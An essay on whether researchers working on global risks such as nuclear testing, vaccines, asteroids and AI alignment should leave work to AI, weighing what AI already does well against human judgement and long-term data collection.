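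The test-ban treaty depends almost entirely on governments agreeing to it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Better ways of detecting small explosions could remove one argument against the treaty. AI might also simulate warheads so well that governments see less need to test them. That would make the treaty easier to accept but less effective at stopping new weapons.

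Vaccine design looks the most suitable for AI, but the rest of vaccine development does not. Moderna needed only days to design its Covid vaccine, so faster design would hardly have changed the date of approval. AI would help much more with diseases such as HIV, for which nobody has found a design that works.

The test does not produce a number, and people could fill in the table differently. The Rethink Priorities team admits that superintelligence might find solutions nobody has imagined, or be persuasive enough to change politics and culture. The team also notes that many predictions about what AI would be bad at have already proved wrong.

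### AI as a researcher in late 2026

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the answer. According to Todd's review of AI forecasts, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems and hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026.

Biology has physical steps as well. AI can design new proteins, but somebody has to make each one and test whether it binds to its target molecule.

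How often the designs need to work depends on how much time and money each failure takes. Suppose one design in nine binds. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a laboratory that makes 20 of them has a 90 percent chance that at least one will bind. That is enough when each test is cheap. But a drug or vaccine must also be safe and work in people. If only one candidate in nine succeeded in clinical trials, the failures would take years and cost a great deal of money. AI can therefore be very useful for finding candidates without doing much to shorten the rest of the process.

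AI does worse at research that calls for judgement. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended projects, where a computer can't check the answer, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, found much the same division in research on AI alignment. AI was rapidly taking over the technical work, but people still had to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which ones mattered. In March 2026 Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. If the same is true of research on other risks, experienced people who can choose good questions become more valuable as AI does more of the other work.

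The gap could close faster in research on AI itself, because AI companies can often measure their results in hours or days. Researchers studying nuclear winter, by contrast, cannot run an experiment to measure how much smoke rises from a burning city.

Researchers have no reason to put off the parts of their work that AI can already do well. A virologist, for example, can use it to search for candidates this year and spend the money she saves on laboratory tests. Waiting makes most sense for tasks that AI cannot do yet but probably will be able to do soon, if nobody needs the results before then.

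### Unfinished research as a guide for AI

A common reply to the case for deferral is that people's unfinished research can still help AI complete the work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues this about AI alignment. AI will be able to take up many lines of research, and someone has to choose among them. The better people understand a line of research, the more precisely they can tell AI what to do. Partial progress would therefore be useful even on a problem that people alone could not solve for decades.

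How much human research adds depends on how it combines with AI research, which is the subject of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. Suppose people have done 10 units of research. If AI adds another 1,000, one more human unit raises the total by about 0.1 percent. If AI instead multiplies the human research by 100, one more human unit raises the total by 10 percent. Routine searching is probably closer to the additive case, since AI can repeat it from the beginning, while a discovery that changes which problem everyone works on is closer to the multiplicative case.

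Some readers of the post were unpersuaded. One thought short timelines still cut the value of long-term research to about a tenth, because it takes time from work that would be useful sooner. The same reader warned that early human work could steer AI towards bad ideas, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe their unfinished projects will matter. Another pointed out that AI will continue a line of research only if whoever controls the AI considers it worthwhile. This is less of a risk for vaccine research than for an unfashionable theory, because governments and drug companies already want vaccines.

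The reply is strongest for data that nobody can collect quickly. A reader who studies ageing made this point about long-term health records, which take decades to build up and which AI will need in order to do better than people. Asteroid surveys are similar. In 2024 astronomers ran new software on archived telescope images and found about 27,500 likely asteroids that earlier searches had missed. This was possible only because other people had taken and kept the images. The virologist could leave much of her search for vaccine designs to AI, but if she wants it to have data in 2032 on how immunity changes over five years, she has to start taking blood samples in 2027.
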